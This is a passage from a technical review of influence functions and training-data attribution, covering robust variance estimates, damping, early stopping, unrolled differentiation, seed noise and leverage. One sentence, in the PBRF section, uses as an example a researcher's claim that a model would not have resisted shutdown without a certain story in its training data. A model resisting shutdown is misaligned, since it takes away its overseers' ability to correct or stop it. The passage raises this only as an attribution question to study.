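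Exact leverages lie between 0 and 1, but leverages computed with the EK-FAC approximation can exceed 1, which makes 1 − hᵢ negative. Nodet and George clip them to at most 0.9999. For an example at that limit, dividing by 1 − hᵢ multiplies the residual by 10,000 and the squared residual by 100 million, so a few clipped examples could dominate the variance for some queries.

#### Simulations

The simulations measure the true variation by drawing 100 fresh datasets and retraining a small network on each. The network learned the curve sin(x)/x under three conditions. When the noise was constant and the inputs followed a bell curve, both estimates matched the variation across retrained networks. When the noise was concentrated near x = 0, the pooled-noise estimate was too low there and too high elsewhere, as in the two-group regression, but the robust estimate stayed close to the true variation.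 When training inputs were scarce near x = 0, the pooled-noise estimate matched the variation due to label noise alone but severely understated the total variation in that region.

This is good evidence for the method in one dimension, with a network of 100 hidden units. It is also their only experiment that checks the size of the variance on an interpretable scale, since the experiments on larger networks test rankings.

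#### Finding noisy and missing groups

For one set of tests, they merged the ten digits of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, into two arbitrary classes. They gave random labels to every training image of one digit and removed another digit from the training set. They then measured how well high variance picked out test images of the affected digits, using AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen affected image ranks above a randomly chosen unaffected one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

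| Test images | Pooled-noise variance | Robust variance | Robust divided by pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, digit with random labels | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| MNIST, digit missing from training | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Fashion-MNIST, garment with random labels | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| Fashion-MNIST, garment missing from training | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.58 |

The ratio detects noisy groups almost perfectly and missing groups poorly, so it is useful for telling the two apart. It also predicted which errors would disappear after label cleaning and further training, with an AUROC of 0.91 on MNIST and 0.94 on Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset made up of clothing photographs.

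The ratio works because, apart from a constant, it is a weighted average of squared leave-one-out residuals over the training set. Each example's weight is the square of the curvature factor that multiplies its residual in an influence score. A high ratio therefore means that the model fits badly on the examples with the most potential to influence the query.

But the ratio is computed from residuals, so it reflects both label noise and approximation error. Nodet and George added the label noise themselves in these tests, so they could safely take a high ratio as a sign of bad labels. On real data, a high ratio might come from approximation error even though the labels are correct, and cleaning them would then achieve nothing.

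#### Predicting mistakes

They also tested whether high variance predicted misclassification by ranking test photographs from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten categories. They compared the results with those from the disagreement among ten separately trained networks. For a ResNet, a type of convolutional network, the AUROC was 0.85 with the pooled-noise variance, 0.86 with the robust variance and 0.88 with the ten networks. For a vision transformer, it was 0.75 with either variance and 0.80 with the ten networks. The variances took minutes to compute, while training ten transformers took hours.

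That is an attractive trade-off, but the result is weak evidence about robustness to misspecification, since the robust version gained only 0.01 on one network and nothing on the other. It also doesn't show that the variances have the right size, because multiplying them all by a constant would not change the ranking. The robust version made more difference when only the network's last layer was used, raising the ResNet's AUROC from 0.67 to 0.82.

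The derivation covers regression with squared error. For the classification tests, Nodet and George trained the networks to output 1 for the right class and −1 for the others, but language models are not trained this way. They also fine-tuned BERT on film reviews, but report only examples of uncertain reviews and no measure of accuracy. They leave for future work an extension to ordinary classification, which would cover large generative transformers.

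#### Less encouraging results

Ghosal and colleagues had much less success with the exact Hessian. They trained networks with one hidden layer of 1 to 20 units on 200 simulated datasets of 1,000 points each, and started some runs from the same weights to remove seed noise. Even so, the infinitesimal jackknife was valid only for networks with very few hidden units and smooth activation functions. In larger networks the Hessian became nearly singular, and the ReLU networks did not give satisfactory intervals for a complicated target function.

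The penalty may explain the contrast with Nodet and George's simulation, which used five times as many units. Ghosal and colleagues added only 0.001 to the diagonal, and only when the Hessian was badly conditioned. Nodet and George used G, which has no negative curvature, and damped it throughout. The two studies also used different target functions, so the choice of matrix may not be the only cause.

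As an alternative, Ghosal and colleagues recommend training many models on random resamples and averaging their predictions. The influence of example i on the average is n times the covariance, across the models, between the number of times i appears in a model's sample and that model's prediction. This method needs no Hessian. Peng and colleagues show that when it uses every possible resample, it amounts to a linear regression of the models' outputs on how often each example appears. The models retrained to compute a linear datamodeling score provide similar data.

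Errors in the scores again add up when squared. With 1,000 examples and 100 models, noise in the covariances would add about ten times the variance between the models to the variance estimate. Ghosal and colleagues subtract an estimate of this excess and typically train 1,000 or 5,000 decision trees, which is not feasible for language models.

Lu, Ie and Sha (2020), in *Mean-Field Approximation to Gaussian-Softmax Integral with Application to Uncertainty Estimation*, compared the inverse Hessian, the inverse of C and the sandwich as estimates of the uncertainty in a classifier's parameters. The inverse Hessian performed best. This is limited evidence against the sandwich, because they tuned the overall scale of the uncertainty on held-out data and tested calibration and the detection of unfamiliar inputs, not variation across training sets. They also caution that the large-sample theory does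 not fully apply to neural networks, because different parameters can produce the same outputs.

Even an exact sandwich estimate would omit part of the variation between trained networks. Huang, Lam and Zhang (2023), in *Efficient Uncertainty Quantification and Reduction for Over-Parameterized Neural Networks*, split a single network's variance into two parts. The first is the variance of an ideal average over random starting weights, which comes from the data. The second is the average variance between starting weights when the data are fixed. The sandwich estimate is meant to capture only the first part.

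### Scores from a posterior distribution

In Bayesian statistics there is a way to obtain influence scores without a Hessian. A Bayesian analysis produces a posterior, a probability distribution over parameter settings given the data, and usually reports the average of f over it. Give each example a weight wᵢ, so that the posterior is proportional to the prior times exp(−Σᵢ wᵢL(zᵢ, θ)). Differentiating the average of f with respect to wᵢ, using the quotient rule, gives

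d E[f]/dwᵢ = −(E[f L(zᵢ, θ)] − E[f] E[L(zᵢ, θ)]) = −Cov(f, L(zᵢ, θ)).

The influence score of example i is n times the derivative of the posterior mean of f with respect to that example's weight, so ψᵢ = −n Cov(f, L(zᵢ, θ)), where the covariance is over the posterior. If parameter settings that give example i a low loss also tend to give a high f, then more weight on that example raises the posterior mean of f. Every score can be estimated from the same set of posterior draws. Some attribution methods for neural networks use the same covariance.

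The formula agrees with the earlier result for the bus queue. With a flat prior, the posterior for the centre θ is a bell curve with mean 5 and variance 1/10. The covariance between θ and the loss on a wait of z minutes is −(z − 5)/10, so the score is z − 5, or 18 for the long wait.

The identity replaces the inverse Hessian with the posterior covariance, which is about H⁻¹/n in large samples. The posterior variance of f is therefore about ∇fᵀH⁻¹∇f/n, the formula that assumes the model is correct. It doesn't contain C, so it doesn't account for real data being noisier than the model implies. In the bus queue example, the posterior standard deviation is 0.3 minutes, whereas the squared scores give 1.9 minutes.

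Giordano and Broderick (2023), in *The Bayesian Infinitesimal Jackknife for Variance*, turned this into a general method. They compute the scores as posterior covariances and take their variance across examples. They prove that, whether or not the model is true, this estimate converges to the correct sampling variance when the number of parameters is fixed and the posterior approaches a bell curve as data accumulate. In models with a separate parameter for each observation, the estimate is generally inconsistent, though they argue it can still be a good approximation. Large neural networks are also far from the fixed-dimension case the proof covers.

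*Robust Standard Errors for Bayesian Posterior Functionals via the Infinitesimal Jackknife* (Luo and Ji, 2026) tested the method on six quantities that psychologists and education researchers often report, such as the share of variance that a model explains. In simulated data with heavy tails and uneven noise, the posterior standard deviation substantially understated the true standard error. The infinitesimal jackknife closely tracked the bootstrap, which refits the model on resampled data, and used roughly a sixtieth of the computation in a typical case. When the model was correct, all three estimates agreed. More data does not correct the understatement, because the posterior standard deviation and the true standard error both shrink like 1/√n, so their ratio stays the same.

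### Freedman's objection

In 2006 the statistician David Freedman argued that robust (sandwich) standard errors add little when the model is nearly right, because the ordinary standard errors are then nearly right too. If the model is badly wrong, he argued, the sandwich may give a good variance for an estimate of a quantity that is of no interest.

For example, the line fitted to the parabola at inputs 0, 1 and 2 gives a prediction at x = 3 that is too low by 10/3. In this case, n times the variance of the prediction is the average of the three squared scores, 8/9, so with 3,000 examples drawn equally from the three inputs, the standard error is 0.017. The prediction is therefore off by almost 200 standard errors, and collecting more data from the same inputs narrows the interval around the same wrong value.

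Ghosal and colleagues found the same pattern in their simulations. For shallow random forests on a complicated function, their intervals consistently contained the average prediction over repeated samples but often missed the true value. Adding a second model to correct the first one's bias made these misses less frequent.

A wrong model can also change what is being estimated. *Variance Estimation for Weighted Average Treatment Effects* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) discusses methods that estimate a treatment's effect among patients who might plausibly have received either treatment. These methods weight each patient using a model of who gets treated. If that model is wrong, the estimate converges to the effect in a differently weighted population, and a robust standard error measures the uncertainty about that effect.

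However, Freedman's dilemma leaves out a middle case, in which the model is wrong only about the noise. In the two-group regression, the model gets both means right, so the target is what an analyst would want, but the pooled-noise variance is still wrong by a factor of five for one group. Uneven noise of this sort is common, and the sandwich estimate is clearly worth having when it occurs.

Giordano and Broderick defend sampling variance on different grounds, as a measure of sensitivity. Their example is a forecast of the 2016 US presidential election from polls. The pollsters chose respondents at random and might have chosen others, so it makes sense to ask how much the forecast would have changed if they had. If it would have changed by much more than the width of its uncertainty interval, it depends too heavily on who happened to be chosen. This warning is useful even to someone who doubts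 the forecasting model.

Another possible reply is that large networks are flexible enough to avoid the problem. Huang and colleagues regard the approximation error of sufficiently wide networks as usually negligible. This reply is weaker for language models, which commonly train on many more tokens than they have parameters and cannot fit everything.

Freedman's objection is weaker for attribution when the claim is about the model itself. Someone who wants to know how strongly a training recipe favours a certain reply can use a robust standard error even though the model is false. The objection still applies to claims about the world that the text describes.

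### Tokens and documents

The derivation assumed independent draws, and tokens from one document are not independent draws. Suppose a document has m tokens whose contributions to its influence score each have variance σ², with correlation ρ between any two. The variance of their sum is

mσ²(1 + (m − 1)ρ).

For a document with 1,000 tokens and a correlation of 0.01, the bracket equals 10.99. Treating the tokens as independent would therefore understate the variance by a factor of about 11 and the standard error by a factor of 3.3. A million such documents contain a billion tokens but carry only as much information about the query as 91 million independent tokens.

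The remedy is to sum the token scores within each document before squaring. If D is the number of documents and S_d is the influence score of document d, the variance is (1/D²) Σ_d S_d². Luo and Ji do the equivalent for data on people in groups, such as pupils in schools, treating each group as one observation. They warn that the estimate needs a large number of groups, however many observations each contains.

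If the model's probabilities were exactly right, this grouping would make no difference on average, as with the cross products in C. The elevenfold increase therefore comes from misspecification, and its size depends on how strongly the errors relevant to the query are correlated.

Documents are not fully independent either, so it would be safer to group them by website and to keep near-copies together even when they appear on different sites. Larger groups are more plausibly independent, but there are fewer of them from which to estimate the variance. If half the corpus came from a single source, no grouping would give a dependable variance estimate.

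### What remains untested on language models

Researchers have also applied variance estimates of this family to large models outside language. Nodet and George describe a 2025 paper on "delta variances" by Schmitt, Shawe-Taylor and van Hasselt, which applied the delta method to large-scale weather forecasting. The paper kept only the diagonal of the Fisher matrix, so it ignored every interaction between parameters. None of these studies compares a sandwich variance for a text-generating model with the actual variation among models trained on fresh samples of text.

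Ghosal and colleagues used a design that would suit such a comparison. They divided records of Beijing house sales into 50 separate training sets, fitted a model to each and built intervals around its predictions. The intervals allowed for sampling error in two models, so each should contain the prediction of a model trained on a different set 95% of the time. Coverage was sufficient for all five kinds of model they tried, none of which was a neural network. One could do the same with a small language model by splitting a corpus by document or by site, although seed noise would have to be handled separately.

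#### The uncertainty of a single score

The infinitesimal jackknife estimates the uncertainty of the behaviour f, not of any one example's influence on it. Each influence score has its own standard error, which one could estimate with the same formula by treating the score as the query, but differentiating H then requires third derivatives of the loss.

In the two-group regression, an example's score on the query (1, 1) is its residual divided by its group's share of the data. Earlier, an example from the first group had a score of 4, and one from the second group had a score of 6. With 100 training examples, random variation in the group means and sizes would give these scores standard errors of about 0.5 and 1.0.

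The difference between the two scores is 2, with a standard error of 1.3. This standard error is larger than the scores' separate errors would suggest, because when one group is bigger the other must be smaller, which moves the scores in opposite directions. In about 7% of samples, the first example would outrank the second, even with the exact Hessian, a fully trained model and no seed noise.

With 10,000 examples, such a reversal would hardly ever happen. A language model has far more training documents, but only a small share may bear on a given query, and many neighbouring scores are likely to differ by much less than the two here. None of the studies above reports a standard error for a single document's score in a language model, so they don't show whether the top-ranked document for a query would still rank near the top with a different sample of training text.

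## Flat directions, unfinished training and random seeds

Influence scores for neural networks would often disagree with the results of retraining even if the model family contained the true distribution, because minima are not unique, training stops early and runs with different seeds reach different parameters. These problems are easy to mistake for misspecification, which can also produce a low correlation between the scores and the results of retraining.

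### Flat directions

A network usually has directions in parameter space along which the loss does not change. Doubling every weight into a ReLU unit, including its bias, and halving every weight out of it does not change the network's outputs. Adding the same number to every input of a softmax does not change its probabilities. A network with more parameters than the data can determine has many more such directions. The curvature along them is zero, so H has no inverse, and there is a whole set of best-fitting parameter vectors instead of one.

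This can happen when the model is true, as in the ice cream example. Suppose a model predicts abx from an input x, where a and b are parameters, and the labels are 2x plus noise. The training set has two examples at x = 1, with labels 1 and 3, so every pair with ab = 2 fits best. At a = 1 and b = 2, the rows of H are (4, 2) and (2, 1), and H has no inverse. We can still use its pseudoinverse, which inverts H where there is curvature and ignores the flat directions. The influence of the second example on the prediction at x = 1 is 1, which is right because the fitted product is the average label and 3 is 1 above it. The influence is also 1 at a = 2 and b = 1. But the influence on a is 0.4 at the first fit and 0.2 at the second. Flat directions therefore do little harm if the query does not change along them.

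Deleting an example can also create a flat direction. Take a linear model with prediction w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and two training examples, A with inputs (1, 1) and B with inputs (1, 0), both labelled 2. Gradient descent from zero fits them exactly with weights (2, 0). Without B, a new run from zero ends at (1, 1), so the prediction at B's inputs falls from 2 to 1. A run that continues from (2, 0) already fits A and does not move. B's residual was zero in the original fit, so its influence score is zero, which matches the continued run but not the new run from zero. This mismatch does not require misspecification, since the true weights could well be (2, 0).

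### Stopping early

Even where there is some curvature, training may stop before the parameters have fully responded to an example. Take one direction with curvature h, and let g be the example's gradient along it. Gradient descent repeatedly moves the parameter against the slope of the average loss, by η times that slope. Now give the example a little extra weight ε throughout training, and let rₜ be the rate at which the parameter after t steps changes with ε. Differentiating a single step gives

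rₜ₊₁ = (1 − ηh)rₜ − ηg.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues give the general version, with random batches and many parameters. If h and g stay constant and r₀ = 0, the solution is

rₜ = −g(1 − (1 − ηh)ᵗ)/h.

As t grows, the response approaches −g/h, the textbook influence function. But when ηht = 0.1, the response is only about 9.5% of that value, so the textbook formula overstates it roughly tenfold.

The error is larger in flatter directions. With η = 0.1 and 1,000 steps, training has fully converged in a direction with curvature 1. In a direction with curvature 0.001, the response per unit of gradient is 95, but the textbook formula gives 1,000. The formula therefore inflates the score of an example that acts mainly through the flatter direction about tenfold relative to one that acts through the steeper direction, which can change their ranking.

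#### Damping as a change of question

Damping replaces 1/h with 1/(h + λ), which also shrinks the response in flat directions. In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) explain that damping is equivalent to adding a penalty of (λ/2)|θ − θ̂|² to the loss. A damped score therefore estimates how the parameters would respond if the loss penalized moving away from their trained values. They also note that, for quadratic losses, early stopping has an effect similar to such a penalty.

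The two responses closely resemble each other if λ = 1/(ηt), which makes them equal in the flattest directions. The table gives each response as a share of the textbook value.

| ηht | Early stopping | Damping with λ = 1/(ηt) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.91 |

With this choice, damping never understates the early-stopped response by more than about 23%. However, researchers often choose λ for other reasons, such as keeping the inversion stable. Bae and colleagues used the same λ, 0.001, for networks trained for 200 epochs and for 1,000 epochs. The match also assumes plain gradient descent with a constant step size. Developers usually train language models with optimisers such as Adam, which rescale each parameter's steps, so no single λ would match early stopping in those models.

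The same formula describes LiSSA, the iterative solver from an earlier section. Stopping LiSSA after 100 terms with α = 1 gave a response of 95 in the flat direction. Training for 1,000 steps with η = 0.1 gives the same response, because α times the number of terms equals η times the number of steps. An unfinished solver can therefore be more accurate than a finished one when the model's training was also unfinished, but this would be luck unless someone chose the number of terms to match the training run.

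### Are influence functions fragile?

In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2021), Basu, Pope and Feizi found that scores often predicted the results of leave-one-out retraining poorly. According to Bae and colleagues, Basu and colleagues argued that accuracy was highly sensitive to the network's width and depth, the strength of weight decay, the method of computing the inverse and the choice of test query. Stronger weight decay improved the agreement between scores and retraining. Epifano and colleagues replied in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (2023) that the procedures for checking the scores might be causing the apparent fragility.

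Bae and colleagues went further and measured where the disagreement comes from. They split the difference between an influence estimate and retraining into five parts:

1. The warm-start gap is the difference between retraining from the original starting weights and continuing from the finished ones, as in the example with A and B.
2. The proximity gap comes from the penalty on moving that damping adds.
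3. The non-convergence gap arises because further training also improves the fit to all the other examples, which has nothing to do with the deleted one.
4. The linearisation error comes from using a derivative for a finite change.
5. The solver error comes from inverting the curvature matrix inexactly.

They call the first three "gaps" because they reflect a different question, not a miscalculation.

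#### The question that damped scores answer

That question is the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF. Let uᵢ(θ) be the network's outputs on example i, and θ̂ the finished parameters, whether or not training has converged. The PBRF gives the parameters that minimise

(1/n) Σᵢ D(uᵢ(θ), uᵢ(θ̂)) − εL(z, θ) + (λ/2)|θ − θ̂|².

The first term penalises changes in the network's predictions on the training data. The second rewards doing worse on example z, with ε = 1/n for a deletion, and the third is the damping penalty. D is a Bregman divergence, which takes the loss at the new outputs and subtracts its straight-line approximation from the old ones:

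D(u, û) = L(u) − L(û) − ∇L(û)ᵀ(u − û).

For squared error and cross-entropy, minimising D amounts to training on the trained model's predictions instead of the real labels. θ̂ is therefore already a minimum when ε = 0, even if the original training was far from finished.

This substitution also removes R, the part of the Hessian that G omits, because R depends on the output errors, and these are zero when the model's targets are its own predictions. The Hessian of the PBRF objective at θ̂ is therefore exactly G + λI, so a score computed with that matrix is the exact derivative of the PBRF, however badly the model fits the real data.

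This does not eliminate the effect of misspecification on retraining. In the earlier exponential fit, where no curve of the assumed form passed through both points, the undamped PBRF responds at a rate of 2/5, while the true refit responds at 2/7. Bae and colleagues define the non-convergence gap as the distance between the PBRF and the response under the original loss with the same damping, so it would include this difference even though the fit had fully converged. In a nonlinear model, then, a large "non-convergence gap" may come partly from misspecification.

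#### What the experiments found

Bae and colleagues trained each model, then repeated the training 20 times, deleting a different random example each time. They computed influence scores with G and LiSSA, and measured each of the five parts by how far it moved the model's outputs on the training data. For logistic regression with a penalty, all five were small. For multilayer perceptrons, an autoencoder, convolutional networks and a two-layer transformer, the three gaps were larger than the two errors. The non-convergence gap was the largest part for the transformer, a small language model trained for 10 epochs on newspaper text.

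They also correlated the predicted changes in test loss with the actual ones for networks trained on handwritten digits. These are the rank correlations:

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Continuing from the finished weights | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
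| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

With 20 deletions, estimates would typically be about 0.2 from zero even if the true correlation were zero, so the differences within the first two columns mean little. The high values for the PBRF are much harder to attribute to chance. LeNet had an ordinary correlation of 0.93 with the PBRF but a rank correlation of 0.52, which could happen if a few large effects were predicted well and many small ones were in the wrong order.

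In further tests on a multilayer perceptron, longer training reduced the non-convergence gap, and stronger weight decay reduced all five parts. The tests showed no strong relationship with depth, whereas Basu, Pope and Feizi had found one. More damping reduced the linearisation and solver errors but widened the proximity gap. Deleting more examples at once sharply increased the linearisation error.

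Damped scores with G agree with the PBRF partly because they are its first-order approximation. The experiments show that this approximation is usually good for a single deletion, which is not obvious for a deep network. They do not show that the PBRF is the quantity users need. Bae and colleagues argue that it suits tasks such as finding influential or mislabelled examples, which don't require exact retraining effects. It is less suited to testing a safety researcher's claim that a model would not have resisted shutdown if its developers had left a certain story out of the training data. The PBRF starts from the finished model and makes it slightly worse at predicting the story while holding its other predictions in place, which is closer to measuring how easily the model could unlearn the story.

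### Differentiating through training

Another response to unfinished training is to drop the assumption of a minimum and differentiate the training run itself. Attribution researchers call this unrolled differentiation. If example z appears in the batch at step s, removing it there changes that step by η times its gradient, and every later step passes the change on. To first order, with Hₖ the Hessian on the batch at step k and ηₖ the step size, the effect on the query is

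ηₛ ∇fᵀ [Π (I − ηₖHₖ)] ∇L(z, θₛ),

where the product runs over all the steps after s. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, use this formula to estimate the effect of removing an example from one particular step of one particular run. (They are a different group from the developers of ASTRA.) Neither a minimum nor a true model is required, but the derivative must be a good guide to the effect of a finite removal.

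Data order matters here, as it does in language model pretraining, where a model may see each document only once. If ηh = 0.01 in some direction, a document's effect in that direction shrinks to 37% after 100 further steps and to 0.004% after 1,000. If ηh = 0.0001, about 90% of the effect remains after 1,000 steps. Ordinary influence functions give two copies of a document the same score regardless of where they appeared in training. Averaging the effect over all positions gives the early-stopping formula again, so in this simple case an early-stopped score describes a typical ordering of the data, not the actual one.

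Wang and colleagues applied their method to a training run of the small language model Pythia-410M on 1% of the Pile, a large text collection. Estimated influence on the final model was high very briefly at the start, low for much longer, and then rose again towards the end. In a separate test, they selected better training batches only during the early and late periods, which together made up less than half of the run, and got about as much improvement as from selecting throughout. Selecting only in roughly the first 4% of the run gave about half the improvement. These results support the finding that timing matters, but the test did not check the estimates for individual documents.

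To make the calculation feasible, they replace each Hessian with the sum of ∇L∇Lᵀ over the batch. They call this a generalised Gauss-Newton approximation, but it uses the real labels, which makes it a batch version of C. The exact formula works when the model is misspecified, but the version they compute shares C's sensitivity to uneven noise and memorised labels.

SOURCE, from *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, divides training into segments and treats the curvature and gradients as constant within each one, so a formula like the early-stopping one applies to each segment. It needs several saved checkpoints but not a record of every step. MAGIC differentiates through the whole run, with the seed and data order fixed. The derivative is exact for that run even if the model is misspecified, but it may not describe a run with another seed.

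### Attribution across random seeds

Mlodozeniec and colleagues treat the effect of deleting an example as a change in the distribution of models over training runs. Deletion may change the average of f, its variance or the distribution's whole shape. In a regression with one input, deleting the example that most affected the overall distribution barely moved the average prediction but made the retrained models disagree much more. Deleting a different example changed the average most. They also used influence functions to choose examples whose removal should reduce the variance between runs of a network trained on handwritten digits, and retraining without those examples did reduce it.

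Fixing the seed does not avoid the problem. Training can be chaotic, so a tiny change in the data may send a run to a different part of parameter space, and deleting one example may shift every later example to a different batch. In a test on CIFAR-10, Mlodozeniec and colleagues removed 5,000 training images that were rated harmful by influence functions. Choosing the images by their average score over ten seeds improved accuracy more, on average, than choosing them separately for each seed.

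They therefore describe leave-one-out retraining as noisy rather than broken. On a small problem, predicted and actual effects were almost uncorrelated in individual runs but strongly correlated when averaged over many seeds. Suppose deleting an example changes the average of f by 0.01, while f varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.1. Estimating the change with a standard error of 0.005 would take 800 runs with the example and 800 without it. Seed noise could explain some of the poor correlations that Bae and colleagues found, because they retrained only once for each deletion.

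#### Influence functions without convexity

Mlodozeniec and colleagues also prove that influence functions emerge from unrolled differentiation as training continues. If the parameters converge to a local minimum, possibly one of many connected minima, the response converges to the pseudoinverse of H times the example's gradient, plus a component in the flat directions. (Their response describes reducing an example's weight, so it has the opposite sign from rₜ above.) They do not assume that the loss is convex or the minimum unique. The main conditions are:

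- The step sizes shrink, but their sum grows without limit.
- At the minima, the example's gradient has no component in the flat directions.
- The nonzero curvatures stay above some fixed positive level.
- Gradient descent with infinitely small steps, started near the minima, converges to them fast enough.

None of these conditions refers to the true distribution, so the theorem also holds for misspecified models. But the limit contains H, so replacing H with G still requires R to be small.

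In a regression on the strength of concrete, the correlation between the effects predicted by unrolled differentiation and those predicted by influence functions rose to about 90% late in training. The query's gradient lay almost entirely outside the flat directions, so the component that influence functions ignore had little effect. It is unclear whether this also holds for language models, which may have many directions of tiny but nonzero curvature. The condition on step sizes is a more definite problem, because the step sizes in any actual run have a finite sum, and directions whose curvature is well below one divided by that sum will not have converged. For those directions, the early-stopping formula is more accurate than the limit.

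A second theorem replaces the training run with sampling from a Boltzmann distribution, in which a parameter setting's probability falls exponentially as its loss rises. As this distribution concentrates on the lowest-loss settings, the best way to approximate the distribution under a slightly reweighted loss is to shift each sampled model by its influence function. This theorem does not require a correctly specified model either, but the reweighted example must have the same loss at all the lowest-loss settings.

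### Sampling around the finished model

Another way to avoid inverting H is to explore the loss near the trained parameters at random. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, build on the identity between influence scores and posterior covariances. The full posterior of a network is too hard to sample, so they use a local version with density proportional to

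exp(−Σᵢ L(zᵢ, θ) − (γ/2)|θ − θ̂|²).

The second term keeps the samples near θ̂. Their estimator works as follows:

1. Start at the trained parameters.
2. Take a gradient step on a random batch, with a pull back towards θ̂, and add random noise.
3. Record the loss on every training example and query of interest.
4. Repeat for hundreds or thousands of steps, usually in several separate chains.
5. Take the negative covariance between each training example's recorded losses and the query's.

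For a smooth loss with a well-behaved minimum, the leading term of the result is the ordinary damped score computed with H, with γ as the damping. The identity does not assume that the model is correctly specified. Because the samples depend on the actual loss, the leading term includes R, which EK-FAC omits. The covariance also depends on more than the gradients and Hessians at θ̂, but it is unclear whether this improves predictions of retraining.

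#### Comparison with EK-FAC

Kreer and colleagues tested the method on a ResNet-9 image classifier with about 2 million parameters, retraining it on 100 random subsets of CIFAR-10 and repeating the whole experiment with five seeds. The method's linear datamodeling score was about the same as EK-FAC's, slightly higher on small datasets and slightly lower on larger ones. Both did better than TRAK and gradient similarity. EK-FAC was about five times faster than the method.

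Each method's score varied substantially from seed to seed. Kreer and colleagues suggest that either the linear datamodeling score is unreliable or influence functions do not capture the real effects of individual examples. Seed noise is a simpler possible explanation, since they trained only one model per subset in each repetition. If this noise were as large as Vary and colleagues estimated for their image classifier, it would reduce the measured correlation by more than half. Kreer and colleagues also computed the influence scores from a model trained for eight epochs but retrained for only one, so the scores and the retrained models came from different stages of training. The two methods also used very different damping. In Kreer and colleagues' settings, γ divided by the effective sample size is 50 for the sampled scores, whereas the damping for EK-FAC was only 10⁻⁸.

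Sampling did worse on a language model. Kreer and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-14M on 4,096 sequences from Wikipedia and again retrained on 100 subsets:

| Method | Linear datamodeling score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.221 | 0.125 |
| Gradient similarity | 0.198 | 0.109 |
| Local Bayesian influence | 0.110 | 0.112 |

The 0.110 was the best result from a wide search over the sampler's settings. Kreer and colleagues attribute the gap to the difficulty of sampling in language models and expect better samplers to close it. This is plausible, but in their language experiments they sampled only the attention weights, which could have left out parameters that mattered. The method keeps R, which EK-FAC drops, so the result at least shows that avoiding one error that misspecification can cause does not guarantee better scores.

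#### Costs

EK-FAC needs a compute-intensive fitting stage before scoring, but can then reuse the result for many queries. Sampling has no such stage, but each draw requires computing the loss on all the training examples and queries of interest. For 400 training sequences and 18 queries, Kreer and colleagues found sampling about 100 times faster on the largest Pythia models they tested, which had up to 2.8 billion parameters. They did not retrain those models, so this result shows only a difference in speed. EK-FAC could be faster with many queries or a large corpus.

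Sampling is particularly convenient for measuring influence between individual tokens, because the recorded losses give the influence of every training token on every query token at once. In Pythia-2.8B, the strongest relationships linked words to their translations and synonyms, and numerals to their spellings. These matches are sensible but are not evidence that removing the matched text would change the model's behaviour.

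The method's main weakness is that a sampler may represent the local distribution poorly, especially where the loss has many flat directions. There is also no agreed way to choose γ or the effective sample size. These choices define the distribution being sampled, so changing them changes what the score measures, just as changing λ does for a damped score.

### Separating these failures from misspecification

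When influence scores correlate poorly with retraining, changing one part of the experiment at a time can narrow down the cause. Averaging over more seeds reduces seed noise, continuing from the finished weights removes the warm-start gap, and longer training reduces the effect of stopping early. None of these steps expands the set of distributions the model family can represent. Longer training is still an ambiguous test, because the errors that make up R also shrink as the network memorises its labels.

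A more direct test would use training data for which the model is correctly specified. One could take a trained language model, keep real text as the context, and replace each next token in the training targets with one drawn from the model's own probabilities. The model family would then contain the true distribution of labels, and the inputs would be unchanged. Networks of the same architecture, retrained on subsets of these data, would still have flat directions, unfinished training and different seeds. If influence scores predicted the behaviour of these networks much better than that of networks trained on the real tokens, misspecification would be a likely reason for the difference. Both conditions would need the same training schedule and enough seeds to correct for noise, because sampled labels could also change the variation between runs.

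## Removing examples instead of reweighting them

Influence scores would misestimate the effect of removing an example even if the model were correctly specified, training had converged and the random seed made no difference. The scores are derivatives that hold the curvature of the loss fixed, but removing an example also removes its contribution to that curvature, which limits how far the parameters move.

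When a line is fitted to y = x² at inputs −1, 0 and 1, removing the point (1, 1) lowers the prediction at x = 1 by 1.67. The influence function predicts a drop of 0.28. The actual drop is six times as large because the point has a leverage of 5/6.

The numbers above don't depend on the line being the wrong model. Suppose the true function were a flat line at 2/3, and noise of 1/3, −2/3 and 1/3 had produced the same three labels. The model would then be correct, and every number would stay the same.

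The algebra confirms this. For least squares, nH is the sum of xᵢxᵢᵀ over the training set, and removing example i takes xᵢxᵢᵀ out of that sum. Since hᵢ = xᵢᵀ(nH)⁻¹xᵢ,

(nH − xᵢxᵢᵀ)(nH)⁻¹xᵢ = (1 − hᵢ)xᵢ, and hence (nH − xᵢxᵢᵀ)⁻¹xᵢ = (nH)⁻¹xᵢ/(1 − hᵢ).

In least-squares regression, the gradient of example i is its residual times xᵢ, so removing the example moves the parameters exactly 1/(1 − hᵢ) times as far as the influence function predicts, where hᵢ is the example's leverage. This factor doesn't depend on the labels. Misspecification can make the residuals larger, which increases both the predicted and actual changes, but it doesn't alter their ratio.

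Without a penalty, the average leverage is the number of coefficients divided by the number of examples. With 100 coefficients and 10,000 examples, it is 0.01, and the predicted effect of removing a typical example is off by about 1%. With 5,000 coefficients, it is 0.5, and removing a typical example has about twice the predicted effect.

### Rescaling by leverage

Let T be the set of removed examples, and gᵢ and Hᵢ the gradient and Hessian of example i. Two estimates of the new parameters are

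- influence function: θ̂ + (nH)⁻¹ Σ gᵢ
- Newton step: θ̂ + (nH − Σ Hᵢ)⁻¹ Σ gᵢ

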